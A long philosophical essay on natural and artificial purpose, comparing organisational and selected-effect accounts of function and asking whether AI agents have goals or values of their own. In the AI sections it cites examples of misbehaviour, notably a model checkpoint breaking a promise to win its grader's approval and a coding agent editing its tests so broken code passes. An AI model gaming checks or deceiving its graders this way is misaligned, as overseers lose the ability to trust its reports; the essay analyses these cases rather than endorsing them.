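In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and enzymes build the membrane's molecules. DNA is the template for the enzymes, and enzymes repair the DNA. This mutual maintenance is called closure. A watch lacks closure because its wheels constrain one another's motion but don't maintain one another. A cell with closure still depends on its surroundings, since it has to take in food and get rid of waste.

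Such a system is *precarious*, meaning that it falls apart unless it keeps working, whereas a stone can last for a million years without any activity. For example, if half the molecules of an enzyme break down every ten hours, a cell that stops making the enzyme will have only one molecule in 32 left after 50 hours.

Mossio and colleagues derive a standard of success from this. A living system has to act in certain ways or it will cease to exist, so its activity matters to the system itself and not just to an observer. A trait has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation, if the organisation produces and maintains the trait, and if other parts contribute in different ways. The heart meets all these conditions. Swampman's heart also meets them as soon as his body begins to maintain it, because none of them requires past generations.

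A trait can have a function without being essential for survival. People can live without sight, for example, but eyes still contribute to the way of life of those who use them.

Activities that destroy the organism are a harder problem for the organisational account. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they suffer internal bleeding and liver damage, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males kept away from females live longer. The selected-effect account can explain why this mating has a purpose, because frantic males left more offspring. On the organisational account, mating seems to work against the male's purposes. Its supporters can reply that reproduction maintains an organisation that includes parents and offspring, but then the purposes belong to that larger organisation rather than to the individual animal.

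### A bacterium in sugar

A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* alternates between running in a fairly straight line and tumbling, which turns it in a more or less random direction. Its receptors and the proteins attached to them compare the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, because the bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs toward more sugar last longer.

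This is enough to get the bacterium to the sugar. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, and each tumble is equally likely to point it either way. On average, it swims 30 micrometres towards the sugar for every 20 away. If we ignore the time spent tumbling, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, or 4 micrometres per second. Unlike the searching mouse, the bacterium has no coordinates for its target.

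Thompson (2011) writes that bacteria swim up a gradient of sucrose because sucrose is food for them, and more of it is better than less. Sucrose is food only for a system that can use it to keep going. Varela (1997) argues more generally that the closure of a living system creates a point of view from which things in its surroundings matter, and that this makes organisms "autonomous, not heteronomously directed".

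Thompson thinks that self-production alone does not justify this conclusion. A system that only produced itself would be either alive or dead, with no better or worse states in between. He therefore adds *adaptivity*, a requirement proposed by Ezequiel Di Paolo. The system must register whether its conditions are improving or getting worse and regulate itself accordingly, as the bacterium does when it changes how often it tumbles. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) similarly grounds biological purpose in regulatory control.

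The bacterium can also make mistakes. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use, because they resemble sugars it can use. The selected-effect account explains the mistake easily, since the receptor spread by leading earlier bacteria to food. The organisational account can also explain it if the receptor leads this bacterium to food on other occasions. But if the bacterium spends its whole life near such a chemical and the receptor never helps to maintain it, it is unclear why following the receptor is an error on the organisational account.

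### The candle flame

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, draws in fresh air and keeps the gas hot enough to burn. Like an organism, it must keep acting or cease to exist. Mossio and colleagues accept that this loop gives a flame a minimal kind of purpose, but deny that its parts have functions. The chemical reactions together produce one pattern, the flame, whereas a cell produces several distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways.

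This depends on how we describe the flame. A more detailed description would include the rising air, the pool of melted wax and the solid rim that holds the pool, all of which the flame helps to shape. The rising air brings the oxygen that keeps the wax melting, and the pool supplies the fuel that keeps the air rising, so each helps to maintain the other. If the number of parts depends on how finely an investigator divides the system, counting them is a poor way to decide whether the system really has a purpose.

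Adaptivity distinguishes organisms from flames more clearly. A candle flame shrinks when its wax runs low, but nothing in it detects the shortage and makes it look for more. A bacterium changes how it swims when the sugar around it declines. A thermostat also regulates something, but its continued existence doesn't depend on the room temperature. The organisational account is most plausible when it requires both self-maintenance, which the thermostat lacks, and regulation, which the flame lacks.

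These conditions do not require cells or carbon, so the organisational account is not limited to living things, though organisms remain its clearest examples. Some related accounts tie purpose more closely to life. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency and that even basic life processes are a form of it. But this does not imply that only living things can be agents.

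### Habits and a glass of ginger ale

Much of what people want has little to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), extend the organisational account from metabolism to behaviour by starting with habits, which can also maintain themselves. They compare a habit to a river, whose water deepens the bed that channels it. Each repetition of an action changes the nerves, muscles and surroundings that support it, making the next repetition easier.

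Dickinson treated habits as the opposite of goal-directed actions. Barandiaran and Rama agree that blind repetition is not goal-directed, and they say a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But they think habits can produce goals, though only as a web of habits that depend on one another, so that each action can help or harm the whole.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular tall glass. The guest finds none in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearby shop has run out of the right brand, but a café has some. The glass isn't in the cupboard, but the guest finds it by the sink. The drink and the glass are both necessary, while the shop and the café are alternatives. If every alternative failed, the guest would give up on ginger ale but might still pursue the purpose it served, such as feeling at ease among friends. Barandiaran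 and Rama place the maintenance of the person's whole web of habits at the top of this structure.

On this view, a goal is a temporary constraint on the whole web and need not be a stored description of an outcome. Barandiaran and Rama picture a ball rolling on an elastic blanket, guided by hollows that it reshapes as it moves. The agent is the whole arrangement that shapes the ball's path. When the agent reaches its goal, the blanket changes shape and the agent moves on to something else. A marble that settles in a bowl, by contrast, leaves the bowl unchanged.

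Failure must also have consequences. The agent may adjust and try again, find another method, or give up and turn to a different goal that fits the rest of its life. Barandiaran and Rama argue that a machine that simply halts or records its failure is indifferent to the result, and that its goal belongs to its designer or user.

Barandiaran and Rama test the account on a well-known mistake made by infants between about 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often reaches for A again. Infants do better if they can stand up instead of sitting, and they rarely make the mistake when the test measures only where they look. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the infant does have the goal of getting the toy, but that the practised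 movement towards A competes with the memory of seeing the toy at B. Infants look at the adults more after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy.

This explains how a goal can arise within a lifetime even if selection never favoured it and it harms the body, as a smoker's goal does. The claim about the top of the structure is less convincing, because someone who emigrates or gives up drinking may be trying to break up an old web of habits. If the new life counts as a continuation of the old web in a different form, then almost any change would count as maintaining the web.

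A living body supports the habits in all of Barandiaran and Rama's examples. But they distinguish the organisation of behaviour from the biological organisation that supports it, and the standards for behaviour come from how the habits depend on one another. Biology therefore seems to be the usual setting here too, provided that something else could make a network of habits precarious.

### The dispute over biological agency

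Some biologists and philosophers go further and use agency to explain what organisms do. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that this is a mistake. They criticize the idea that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physical mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

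DiFrisco and Gawne see goal-directed behaviour as something biologists have to explain, not as an explanation itself. In their view, an animal forages effectively because ancestors that did so left more offspring, and its nerves and hormones determine how it forages. Calling the animal an agent with the goal of eating only describes the same behaviour again. Some animals, including humans, also represent goals in their minds, and people can invent goals as arbitrary as those of a sport. But apart from these cases, DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals that agency could explain.

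DiFrisco and Gawne argue that even behaviour that works against reproduction is not evidence that an organism has a goal of its own, separate from the ends that selection favours. Some insects, for example, lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. On DiFrisco and Gawne's account, the insects seek such surfaces only because they used to be a reliable sign of water.

They also think that the concept of agency is of no use in experiments. Researchers studying how a wound heals can block a signalling molecule and see what happens, but they cannot remove the organism's agency and leave everything else in place. The "goal" of healing also does not help them predict when a wound will fail to heal. The claim that an organism as a whole controls its parts has the same problem, because nobody can change the whole without changing some part or property of it.

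DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the idea that simple organisms make choices in a useful sense. When glucose is scarce and lactose is available, *E. coli* switches on a group of genes for digesting lactose. Two molecular regulators explain this switch, even if we call it a decision, and some non-living chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns. They argue that treating the bacterium as an agent to a small degree does not help explain how human agency evolved, and compare it to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly a little.

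Defenders of organismal agency reply that the critique misdescribes their position. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologist Sonia Sultan says that she and her colleagues use "agency" to mean a physical outcome of natural processes that involves no conscious desire and that researchers can test for. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He regards agency as a phenomenon that has mechanisms, not as a rival to mechanistic explanation, and compares it to photosynthesis, which we still talk about even though we can describe the molecules that absorb light.

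Ball also argues that natural selection gives organisms their goal-directedness but does not explain how it works. Hunger is an adaptation, but knowing this is not enough to explain how the brain produces it or to predict what a hungry animal will do. A hungry fox may chase a hare, stay with its cubs, or decide that the hare is too far away. All these responses have evolutionary origins, so knowing that they are adaptive is not enough to predict which one will occur. Ball wants a theory of how organisms set immediate goals and settle conflicts between them.

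This reply answers the claim that selection leaves nothing more to explain. It is weaker against the complaint about experiments, because DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the fox's behaviour has mechanisms and would study those directly. The comparison with photosynthesis also assumes what Ball needs to show. Photosynthesis is a useful category because researchers have found the chemistry its instances share, but it is not yet clear that a fox's brain and a bacterium's receptors share anything comparable. In the Quanta essay, Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a grander word for the ability to respond differently to different conditions.

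Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific account of agency should locate it among the causes in nature and show that explanations cannot do without it. The second requirement may be too strict, since an explanation can be useful even if another could replace it. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that goal-based explanations can be shorter and easier to compute than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

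Birdsong may also provide the required evidence of a goal distinct from the behaviour's actual result. *Mistakes in action* (2025) describes song learning and nest building as things a bird has to practise and evaluate against a standard of correctness. A researcher could look for that standard in the bird's brain while its song is still wrong. Bacteria do not practise in this way, so the example supports attributing goals to some animals but not to all living things.

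DiFrisco and Gawne's critique is compatible with most of the organisational account. They accept that a cell's parts depend on one another and keep the cell going, and object only that biologists can explain this without the word "agency". A defender of the account can agree, because on this account the bacterium's purpose is the way its ordinary mechanisms maintain it, not a further cause.

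## Whether an AI system can have purposes of its own

A machine could in principle satisfy the organisational account, but it is less clear whether any current AI system does. The most tempting candidates are systems with learned goals that their makers never wanted, such as the late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise in order to win its grader's approval. If nobody gave the checkpoint that goal, it may seem that the goal must be its own.

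### Goals that nobody wanted

*AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026) summarises the view Shea defends in a paper for the journal *Mind & Language*. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he holds that organisms have purposes of their own, while current AI agents act for externally imposed purposes, even when they pursue goals that people did not want them to pursue.

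A goal that nobody wanted can still come from outside the system. Suppose a ship's autopilot has a faulty compass and steers for the wrong port. Its behaviour is goal-directed, since it corrects for wind and current all the way, but few people would call that port the autopilot's own purpose. The heading set by the crew and the compass error together explain the destination. The same may be true of a learned goal, if a flawed grader and a training procedure explain it completely.

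Shea thinks, in nature, purposes of one's own arise together with goal-directed behaviour, in a way that has no counterpart in current AI systems. He denies that only living matter could have them. AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees tiny hints of this already, but people could also choose to keep developing them as increasingly powerful tools.

A defender of the organisational account could reach the same verdict on current systems with this argument:

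1. A purpose is a system's own only if acting on it helps to keep the system going.
2. What today's AI agents do does not keep them going, because people supply the electricity, replace the hardware and decide which models to run.
3. So today's AI agents have no purposes of their own, whatever goals they pursue.

The first premise is too narrow as it stands, because it excludes the male *Antechinus*, which mates until it dies, and the smoker who wants a cigarette. Barandiaran and Rama's version includes the smoker, because it also counts a web of habits that sustains itself. It doesn't obviously include a coding agent. A person's habits fade without practice, but once a network is trained, its weights stay the same however rarely anyone runs it, so its habits don't depend on its acting on them.

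One objection to the second premise is that companies keep the models customers like and retire the others, so a model's good work helps to pay for its electricity. But a watch's owner is also more likely to repair it if it keeps good time, and this doesn't give the watch a purpose of its own. A sheepdog is a harder case, since the shepherd feeds it because it is useful. However, the dog digests the food, heals its own cuts and would hunt if the shepherd disappeared, whereas the models in a data centre would run only until something broke if the staff disappeared.

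In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane gives a different reason for the same conclusion. A footballer's attempt to run past a defender makes sense only as part of trying to score, and scoring makes sense only as part of the game. AI agents also invent sub-goals, sometimes surprising ones, but Cochrane argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who program and instruct the agents. This fits a coding agent that reproduces a bug because the user wants the calendar fixed, but not the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level, since doing so is not a step towards anything its designers wanted. Cochrane also thinks living beings can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. The CoinRun agent has no such processes,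 so this claim does cover it.

### History, precariousness and materials

The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein are more pessimistic about machines than Shea. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), they conclude that machines are unlikely ever to develop even minimal agency of their own. They think that when a machine appears to be an agent, the agency belongs to the people who made it.

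Soto and Sonnenschein adopt a definition in which an autonomous agent acts by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in a particular environment. The agent must also change its surroundings for its own benefit, anticipate outcomes, choose among options and be capable of failing. They hold that cells are the simplest things that meet this definition. A virus does not meet it because it can do nothing without a host cell. An ecosystem does not meet it either, although it contains agents.

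Part of Soto and Sonnenschein's case against machines concerns history. An organism comes only from another organism, and its features depend on a long series of accidents, whereas a flame can start wherever the conditions are right, and a physicist can study it without knowing about any earlier flame. They cite the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that if the history of life could run again, evolution would take a radically different path. Evolution also creates possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance. Once fish had swim bladders, for example, bacteria had a new place to live.

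If agency requires descent from an earlier organism, however, the first organisms could not have been agents, and their offspring could not have inherited agency from them. The natural answer is that agency developed gradually as chemical systems became better at maintaining themselves, but then descent was not required at the start, and we would need another reason to require it of machines. Evolutionary history is more convincing as evidence than as a requirement. The only process known to have produced systems with purposes of their own took billions of years, and engineers are not trying to repeat it. This supports Soto and Sonnenschein's claim, which is only that machines are unlikely to have purposes of their own.

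Soto and Sonnenschein identify a more relevant difference in their argument from precariousness. An organism has to find food, avoid being eaten and keep replacing its own parts. They quote the anatomist Xavier Bichat's observation that physics has no distinction between normal and pathological. A planet cannot be ill, and a computer can be broken only by the standards of someone who wants to use it. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether the AI or its creator would judge if the AI's actions had succeeded. When a coding agent is trained, its success is measured with tests that other people wrote.

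This describes present systems well, but it doesn't establish a permanent barrier. Something can be precarious even if it can be paused. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, stop almost all their chemical activity and revive years later when they get wet, but once active they must feed and repair themselves or die. The fact that operators can stop software, store it and start it again a year later is therefore a weak reason, though a common one, for thinking that software could never be precarious. We have to look at what the system must do while it is running.

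Soto and Sonnenschein's remaining argument is that what an organism does cannot be separated from the particular molecules it consists of, whereas a hammer can be made from steel or stone and the same program can run on different computers. They infer that agency, too, is inseparable from its natural materials. This inference is weak. Every known agent with purposes of its own consists of such molecules, but every known agent also lives on or near the Earth, and that does not show that agency requires living there. To exclude machines, we would need to know what these materials contribute that others could not. If their contribution is that they wear out and the organism has to rebuild them, this is the same as the argument from precariousness.

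In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, the physicist Adam Frank (2026) raises a worry about how anyone could investigate whether a machine has purposes of its own. He borrows Varela's distinction between a "logic of autonomy" and a "logic of control", in which one studies a system from the outside by looking at what it is made of and how its parts interact. Frank counts every living thing as an autonomous agent that makes its own goals and meaning, and asks whether machines do too. The outside view may be more useful here than the distinction suggests, since an engineer can use it to check whether a machine's parts maintain one another and what happens to the machine when it stops working.

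### Tomasello's kinds of agent

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello compares natural and artificial agents by how they organise their behaviour. He argues that people who want more human-like AI could learn from the evolution of agency. On his account, the animals in the human lineage had a series of distinct, increasingly complex "agentive architectures", and humans then began to form shared agencies coordinated through language.

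Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, describes four types of agency: goal-directed in early vertebrates, intentional in early mammals, rational in early apes and shared in early humans. Roughly, a lizard pursues an insect and checks whether it is getting closer. A squirrel can also hold back and compare two routes before it jumps. An ape can reflect on its own decision and on why things happen, and people can agree on a joint goal and hold one another to it.

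A present-day coding agent shows some behaviour of every type in Tomasello's sequence. It checks whether its repair worked, compares possible repairs before choosing one, criticises its own reasoning and divides work with other agents by exchanging messages. It acquired these abilities in a different order, since a language model starts with text that people have already written, whereas shared language came last in Tomasello's sequence. The comparison helps engineers identify which kinds of self-control an AI system lacks.

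Tomasello's types of agency differ in how an agent regulates its behaviour, not in where its goals come from, so we can't use them to determine whether a system's purposes are its own. This hardly matters for animals, since a lizard that chases insects also needs to eat. Rosslenbroich and colleagues argue against Tomasello that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. They are clearly right about animals, but an AI system could regulate its behaviour in the same ways without being alive, and we can't assume that it would also have purposes of its own.

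According to Tomasello's *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), nature cannot prepare an organism for everything that might happen to it, so it "builds" some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how to reach them and monitor the results. An engineer might give the same reason for building an AI agent. If nature built us for its own ends, so to speak, our purposes may be no more our own than a machine's.

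### The survival machine

Dennett made an argument of this kind in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, against the belief that human thoughts have meaning in their own right while a machine's states have only the meaning that people give them. The argument applies equally to purposes.

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until then. The capsule needs power and protection while you are unconscious. A fixed building might lose its energy supply or stand in the way of a new road, so you design a large robot to carry the capsule, search for energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee four centuries of events, so the robot has to set its own sub-goals and change its plans. Other sleepers have robots too, and yours may have to cooperate with them or compete with them for fuel. In time it may take up projects that do you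 no good.

If an artefact's purposes always belong to its maker, then all the purposes of the robot you designed to preserve you are borrowed from you, however independent it becomes. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms, including people, as survival machines for their genes. By the same reasoning, our purposes are borrowed too, because natural selection designed us to preserve genes. Dennett accepts this conclusion. He thinks human purposes are as real as any could be, and that they derive from a process that has no mind and represents nothing.

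The obvious reply to Dennett is that you built the robot for a purpose you already had, whereas genes do not want anything and natural selection had no purpose to pass on. If "borrowed" means that somebody else wanted the system to do something, the robot's purposes are borrowed and ours are not. If it only means that an earlier process explains why the system has its purposes, both are borrowed, but purposes borrowed in this sense can still be our own. Dennett's argument works against anyone who moves from the weaker meaning to the stronger one, but it doesn't show that being selected is the same as being wanted for a job.

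Suppose instead that you die in the fiftieth year because of a fault the robot cannot detect. The robot can no longer achieve the purpose you gave it, but it goes on finding fuel and repairing itself for another 350 years, which now sustains only itself. On the organisational account, the robot already had the purpose of maintaining itself while you were alive, alongside the one you gave it, so a system can have both a designer and a purpose of its own.

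The survival machine is a convincing example because it has to find its own energy for centuries, but today's AI agents do not have to find any. It is a good reason to reject one of the ideas behind Soto and Sonnenschein's conclusion, that anything people design can only have externally imposed purposes. It gives no reason to think that a coding agent already has a purpose of its own.

### Training as a source of function

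Reinforcement learning strengthens computations that lead to reward. A defender of the selected-effect account could therefore say that a trained network's learned goal has a function, and that this function depends on what training rewarded, regardless of what the developers intended. Barandiaran and Rama note that Shea's 2018 work allows biological functions to have several sources.

Whether the selected-effect account gives an AI system a purpose of its own depends on the case. On this account, the heart's function is the effect that better hearts needed in order to spread. The CoinRun agent learned to run right, but it would have earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin and the full reward for finding a coin somewhere else. So the function of its running is to get the coin, as the designers intended. When it runs past a coin in a new level, the account implies that it is malfunctioning,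 like a heart that quivers, and does not support the idea that it has a new purpose of its own.

If training can create functions at all, the selected-effect account does give a learned goal a function that no designer intended when an agent has learned to edit its tests. A broken program with edited tests earned the full reward, so training selected for passing the tests. The function of the test-editing is therefore to get the tests to pass, and the agent performs it perfectly.

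One reply is that the function still belongs to the developers because they set up the selection, but rice farming is a counterexample. Farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they can tell apart from rice, so over many generations some barnyard grass has come to look very like rice. The farmers did the selecting, but the resemblance serves the grass and is the opposite of what they wanted. An agent that fools its grader seems to be a similar case.

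But the grass survives because it resembles rice, and it is much harder to say what the agent gains from editing tests. Gradient training usually adjusts the weights of one network rather than keeping successful networks and destroying the others. If anything benefits, it is the habit of editing tests, which fits Barandiaran and Rama's comparison of a single habit to a parasite well. The agent has acquired an unintended function, but its continued existence doesn't depend on performing it.

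This reply is weaker when developers choose between whole models. They discard unsuccessful versions and use successful ones to generate training data for the next, so a trait can spread from one model to its successors because it impressed the people choosing. Such a lineage begins to resemble the barnyard grass, but the resemblance is far from complete, because people still copy and maintain the models at every step, whereas the grass makes its own seeds. The resemblance would be closer if models arranged their own copying.

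### Designed cells and robots that pay their way

Engineered life separates questions that usually go together in nature. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. The rest of the cell still came from an ordinary bacterium. Suppose chemists later assemble a whole cell from simple ingredients, following their own design, so that it will produce insulin.

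A bacterium designed and built from scratch to produce insulin has an externally imposed purpose. But it also takes in food, repairs its membrane and dies if these processes stop, so on the organisational account it has purposes of its own from the moment they begin. Because it has no ancestors, the selected-effect account gives its parts no biological functions until selection has acted on its descendants. Soto and Sonnenschein's argument from history also counts against its having purposes of its own, although the bacterium is as precarious as any other cell. Yet it seems strange to say that sugar is good for a natural bacterium but not for a designed one that is identical molecule for molecule and in the same surroundings. If that is right, a designed origin does not rule out purposes of its own, at least in a living thing.

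Many robot vacuum cleaners already keep themselves charged by returning to a charging station when their batteries run low. The battery powers the wheels, and the wheels take the robot back to the charger, which looks like the kind of loop that the organisational account requires.

Recharging its battery maintains the robot's supply of energy but not its organisation. The charge is only fuel. The robot's constraints, in Montévil and Mossio's sense, are its wheels, sensors, circuits and program, and nothing the robot does repairs or replaces them. When a wheel wears out, the owner buys another. The robot therefore has at most the minimal kind of purpose that Mossio and colleagues attribute to a flame.

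The same goes for a delivery robot that has to earn its electricity, if electricity is all it buys. Suppose instead that it also orders spare parts and fits them itself. Its arms replace its wheels, its wheels carry it to customers and suppliers, and its income pays for new arms. Its parts then maintain one another, but if it goes without work for too long, its savings run out and it begins to break down. If it also takes on more work when its savings are falling, it regulates itself in the way Thompson requires of organisms.

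Soto and Sonnenschein would reply that a real agent generates its own material, while this robot buys parts that people have made. Organisms import working parts as well. Some sea slugs take chloroplasts, the structures that capture light, from the algae they eat and keep them working in their bodies for weeks or months. The slug makes nearly everything else itself, so it differs greatly in degree from the robot. But it's hard to see why a part that a system obtains, installs and depends on could never count as one it maintains. The robot would therefore be a borderline case on a strict reading of the organisational account and a clear case on a looser reading.

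*Artificial Id* (2026), an early experiment on this question, reports that an adaptive drive tied to the consequences of behaviour can arise without anyone giving the adaptive controller a task-specific objective. The paper attributes agency only to the persisting process formed by a population and its body, not to the temporary controller that occupies one body. It separates this claim from claims about subjective experience or biological cognition.

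That restriction matters for AI systems because it is often unclear which thing would have the purpose. A language model may be a stored file, many conversations running at once, or a series of versions. A purpose that keeps one of these going may do nothing for the others. For example, a run of a coding agent ends when its job is done, and the file it came from is unaffected. *Artificial Id* observes that in agents built on such models, external machinery still organises the objectives, the evaluation, and when the agent continues or stops.

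### Agents that revise their goals

Others think AI systems are already acquiring purposes of their own by a different route. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is moving from externally imposed objectives to "self-maintained purpose". Its central concept is *synthetic teleology*, an artificial system's engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through ongoing self-evaluation.

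The article distinguishes this from accounts that base an artefact's purpose on its designer's intentions, a history of selection or a fixed reward. According to the article, older AI programs usually reasoned about a task that someone else had set, while newer agents also reason about their goals, plans and standards of success, and revise them as they work. The article does not take autonomy to imply consciousness, and instead proposes measurable signs of purposiveness, including "teleological coherence" and "adaptive recovery".

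Agents certainly do revise goals. A coding agent asked to fix the crash on 29 February may discover that the fault lies in a date library that several programs share. It may then adopt the goal of repairing the library, find that this would break another program, and settle for a change to the calendar. In symbols,

g_(t+1) = f(g_t, e_t),

where g_t is the agent's current goal, e_t is its evaluation of how things are going, and f is the rule by which it revises the goal. All three goals serve the user's request, and the rule f comes from training and instructions. The agent has changed its sub-goals, and Cochrane's comparison with the footballer still applies.

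A system can revise its goals more deeply than this without having a purpose of its own. Some household thermostats learn when people are at home and change their target temperatures accordingly. Such a device sets a new goal, observes how the residents respond and revises the goal again, but it does so for the residents' comfort. A bacterium swimming towards sugar revises nothing that deserves to be called a goal, yet it is the organisational account's standard example of a system with a purpose of its own. So on that account, revising goals is neither sufficient nor necessary for having such a purpose.

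A defender of synthetic teleology can answer that nobody chooses the rule by which they revise their goals. People get theirs from genes, parents and experience, and we don't conclude that their goals belong to their parents. This is a fair answer to an objection based only on where the rule came from, but it leaves open whether the result of a revision makes any difference to the agent. A person who keeps adopting goals that fail has a worse life as a result, whereas when a coding agent does so, the user ends the run and the next one starts from the same weights.

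*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes agentic systems as self-maintaining circuits, in terms borrowed from Maturana and Varela. An agent that keeps a plan and a log in two files seems to fit this description only partly. The plan guides what the agent does, the results go into the log, and the log shapes the next plan, but the files are not precarious, since they would stay on the disk unchanged if the agent did nothing. The agent's working memory comes a little closer. A long job can fill the space available for text, so the agent has to condense what it has written, and it may lose its goal if it leaves it out of the summary. The agent therefore has to act to keep its goal in existence, which may be the most lifelike feature of such systems. In most cases, though, the goal is still a user's request, and losing it does no damage to the model.

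An agent whose revised goals affected its own future would be a stronger candidate for having purposes of its own. It might carry its memories from job to job, lose abilities it did not use, and have to choose work that kept the rest of its habits going. This would be close to Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits, even without a body that needed food. Goal revision would then be part of how the system kept itself going, and the dispute between synthetic teleology and the organisational account would largely disappear.

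### Verdicts on particular systems

On a more permissive view, the source of a goal does not matter. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as any system that can promote its goals, including cells, people and social groups. It treats intelligence as a matter of degree, with the lowest forms needing only persistence and plasticity. This makes it easy to compare very different systems, but it does not distinguish between a coding agent that promotes a user's goal well and one that does the same for a goal that comes from a flawed grader or its own needs.

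The accounts therefore differ most on systems that are both designed and self-maintaining. Shea reaches the same verdict as the organisational account on bacteria and today's AI agents, and he leaves open what future systems might become. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to the case, counting training as a form of selection.

| System | Selected effects | Organisational account | Soto and Sonnenschein | Synthetic teleology | *Mind Everywhere* |
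|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outside its scope | Yes |
| CoinRun agent that runs past the coin | No, it malfunctions | No | No | No | Yes, it promotes a goal |
| Coding agent that edits its tests | An unintended function | No | No | Only if it revises its goals | Yes |
| Agent that revises its goals | Depends on what training rewarded | Only if this keeps it going | No | Yes | Yes |
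| Vacuum cleaner that recharges itself | No | Minimal at most | No | No | Yes, to a small degree |
| Robot that earns and fits its own parts | Only with a history of selection | Yes, on a loose reading | Unlikely | Only if it revises its goals | Yes |
| Cell designed from scratch | Only after selection on its descendants | Yes | Doubtful, as it has no parent | No | Yes |

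## When values can be attributed to an AI system

A developer may say that its model values honesty, and a user may complain that a chatbot cares more about politeness than being right. Such claims could be true even of a system without a purpose of its own, because values can come from others, as most of a child's first values do. Whether the claims are true depends on what a value is and which part of the system has it.

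### Goals, preferences, dispositions and values

Suppose a journalist has to finish an article by Friday. Finishing it is a *goal*, an outcome that she works towards and can reach. She also has *preferences*, which rank options. For example, she would rather interview people than read reports. Her habit of opening with a short sentence is a *behavioural disposition*, a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances, and she may never have noticed it. Finally, she *values* accuracy, which, unlike a goal, is never completed. It counts for or against what she might do in every article she writes, and it may give her a reason to miss the Friday deadline.

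A coding agent might have goals, preferences, dispositions and values. Suppose its goal is to repair a calendar app. If it picks the shorter of two working repairs, it shows a preference, and if it adds a comment to every function, it shows a disposition. If it values honesty, it will tell the user that it hasn't tested the repair on older phones, even if the user would be happier not knowing.

Dispositions are the easiest to establish, because an observer only has to count how often a behaviour occurs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes this approach to qualities such as truthfulness and sycophancy, which it treats as consistent patterns of behaviour. But a disposition isn't enough to show that something has values, since salt is disposed to dissolve in water and has none. Wanting something isn't enough either. The philosopher Gary Watson described a squash player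 who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. The desire may be strong for a moment, but the player sees nothing good in acting on it.

### Conditions for having a value

One plausible condition is stability. Harry Frankfurt argued that caring about something, unlike wanting it, can't last only a moment, because caring guides what we do over time. A language model's answers about what it prefers should also stay the same when the question is reworded. If a model chooses one outcome when the options are labeled "A" and "B" and the other when they are labeled "1" and "2", its answers reveal little about which outcome it prefers. Stability doesn't require the same action in every situation, since someone who values kindness may be gentle with one friend and blunt with another.

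Economists and decision theorists require *consistent trade-offs* before attributing values to an agent, because they describe what it values by how it ranks options. Other accounts require less. Elizabeth Anderson denies that we value everything on one scale, so on her view someone who refuses to put a price on a friendship may still value it greatly. Still, something that never outweighed anything else would hardly count as a value. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) applies a test of this kind to whether an AI cares about its own welfare. An AI that does should have coherent preferences about what happens to it and make different trade-offs as the consequences become more or less intense.

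A value should also have some *influence on action*, not just on speech. Dennett's intentional stance requires this, because it attributes desires in order to predict behaviour. Watson's account allows a weaker link between values and action, because it identifies a person's values with what the person would judge good in a calm moment. A smoker can therefore value health and go on smoking.

The last condition is *treating the value as a reason*. Michael Bratman holds that valuing something involves a policy of giving it weight when deciding what to do. The journalist meets this condition when she drops a good quotation because she can't confirm it. An editor's software that deletes unconfirmed quotations would produce the same article without giving accuracy any weight in a decision. David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, which requires attitudes towards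 one's own attitudes. Dung takes a related view of acting for reasons in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, on which a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then revise or endorse them.

Unlike these accounts, Samuel Scheffler's explicitly makes emotion part of valuing. He holds that someone who values a friendship believes it is good, treats it as a source of reasons, and is prone to emotions about it, such as distress when it ends. If emotions have to be felt, a system that feels nothing can't value anything in this sense.

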